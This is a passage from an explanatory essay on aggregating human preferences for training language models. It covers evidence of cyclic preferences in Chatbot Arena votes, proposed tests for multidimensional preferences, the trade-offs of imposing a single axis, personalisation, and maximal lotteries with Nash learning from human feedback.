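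A single score for everyone is even more restrictive. If it predicts 70% for a against b and for b against c, it must predict 84% for a against c. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) measured departures from this pattern in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the results was "cyclic", meaning that no set of scores could produce it. In simulated votes that followed a single score, the average was 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%.

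This is good evidence against a single score, but a cyclic part in this sense need not be a majority cycle. The example with 70%, 70% and 55% has a cyclic part but no majority cycle. In another analysis of Chatbot Arena data, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 beat every other selected model head to head. Xing also points out that the pattern can come from combining votes on different questions or from differences in how easily people notice what separates two answers, neither of which requires users to have different tastes.

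Other reports of cycles provide even less evidence about users. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) both test programs on cyclic preferences that the researchers constructed from ratings. For example, one answer might beat a second on honesty, the second beat a third on helpfulness, and the third beat the first on truthfulness. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, speed and length as voters that rank language models, and finds at least one cycle in 51 of 57 subject areas. Such measures often conflict, like the measures of city life discussed earlier. None of this work shows a majority cycle among users over the answers to a single question.

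A better test would need several steps:

1. Several hundred people each rank the same five answers to each of many questions, and repeat some of the rankings later.
2. Researchers fit models with one, two and three dimensions to some of the questions and predict the rankings on the rest. This checks whether users keep the same positions when the subject changes.
3. The researchers simulate users who differ along only one line and contradict themselves as often as the real people did in their repeated rankings. If a second dimension improves predictions much more for the real users than for the simulated ones, one line is not enough.
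4. They count majority cycles separately, since users may differ in two dimensions without producing a cycle over the answers on offer.

Chawla and colleagues ran a similar test on language models' own choices. They repeated each comparison with different wordings and with the answers in both orders, then tested the results against a baseline that assumed a single noisy ranking. They rejected that baseline in nearly all cases, and allowing several rankings often improved predictions of held-out choices.

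Running the full test on people would require new data. Shenfeld and colleagues note that most data sets do not have several users judging the same pair of answers. Zhang and colleagues have since published 2,582 sets of answers, each judged by at least ten people, but ten people are too few to measure a population's majorities reliably.

### Arguments for and against imposing a line

A developer could also choose a line in advance. Suppose it wants a default for how strongly a chatbot warns about risks when answering medical questions. It could publish examples of five levels of warning, ask users which they like best, and adopt the median answer. If preferences over the levels are single-peaked, no majority would prefer another level, and nobody could gain by exaggerating.

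A reward model does not have this protection. In the example with colours, the three people who like blue best could pretend to prefer green to red. Blue would then win with six Borda points, against five for green and four for red. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists resistance to such manipulation among the unsolved problems of systems that learn how to combine preferences.

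People can also inspect five levels and a median more easily than the hidden features of a neural network, and they can object if they think the levels are badly chosen. A simple model may predict better when data are scarce. In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that allowing for differences between users could reduce accuracy if each user had supplied too few comparisons.

The main objection is that placing users on a line misclassifies those who differ in other ways. Suppose a developer ranks users from religious to secular, and the secular answers in its data tend to be shorter. A religious user who likes short answers will often choose them, so the program will place her on the secular side, and more data of the same kind would not correct this. If she later asks for help with a bereavement, she may get an answer that leaves out her faith.

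The developer's choice of axis also influences whose preferences prevail. Suppose three users want formality levels of 2, 5 and 8 out of ten, and caution levels of 5, 9 and 2. If the developer lets the median user's whole ranking decide, the second user prevails when users are ordered by formality, and the first when they are ordered by caution. Chen and colleagues object to axes chosen by designers because people's preferences are more complex than such axes allow. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, warn more generally that centrally chosen objectives may impose the developers' values on everyone.

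Inferring the structure from data reduces but does not remove this power, because developers still choose which answers people compare. Zhang and colleagues found that when they drew four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. If hardly any answers reflect traditional values, a program cannot learn who would have preferred them.

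Imposing a line therefore seems easier to defend for a single setting whose levels have a natural order than for users' preferences as a whole. People would have to agree on the order of a few levels in the single-setting case. Extending the line to all their preferences requires one ordering of users to fit every question, and the available evidence gives little reason to expect that.

### Personal answers and lotteries

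For many questions, a chatbot can give different people different answers, so nobody has to combine their rankings and majority cycles are no obstacle. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this kind of personalisation with 28 volunteers, using 15 comparisons to learn each person's weights. In later comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's standard one 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

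Personalization cannot settle what a chatbot should refuse to do for anyone. Guan and colleagues propose that the chatbot should follow personal preferences within limits set by shared values such as honesty and harmlessness. But people disagree about those limits too, so the developer still needs a way to make some decisions collectively.

For such decisions, Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend a maximal lottery, which gives each answer a probability. To compare two lotteries, we draw an answer from each, hold a majority vote between the two answers, and average the margin over all possible draws. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery has a positive average margin against it. A Condorcet winner, if there is one, gets a probability of 100%. In Condorcet's example with 60 voters, a beats b by 6 votes, b beats c by 24, and c beats a by 10. Each answer's probability is proportional to the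 margin between the other two, which gives 60% for a, 25% for b, and 15% for c.

This method does not need to be given an axis. If the number of users is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, it chooses the median user's favourite anyway. Adding near-copies of an answer does not change the other answers' chances of being chosen, so the method also avoids the problem with green in the colour example.

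Nash learning from human feedback approximates such a lottery. Developers train a program to predict which of two answers people will prefer, without scoring either one. They then train two language models against each other, rewarding each for answers that people would prefer to the other's. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the resulting model gives varied answers exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. They present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only when there is no such winner. In the colour example, the lottery always picks blue, so the two people who like red best never get it.
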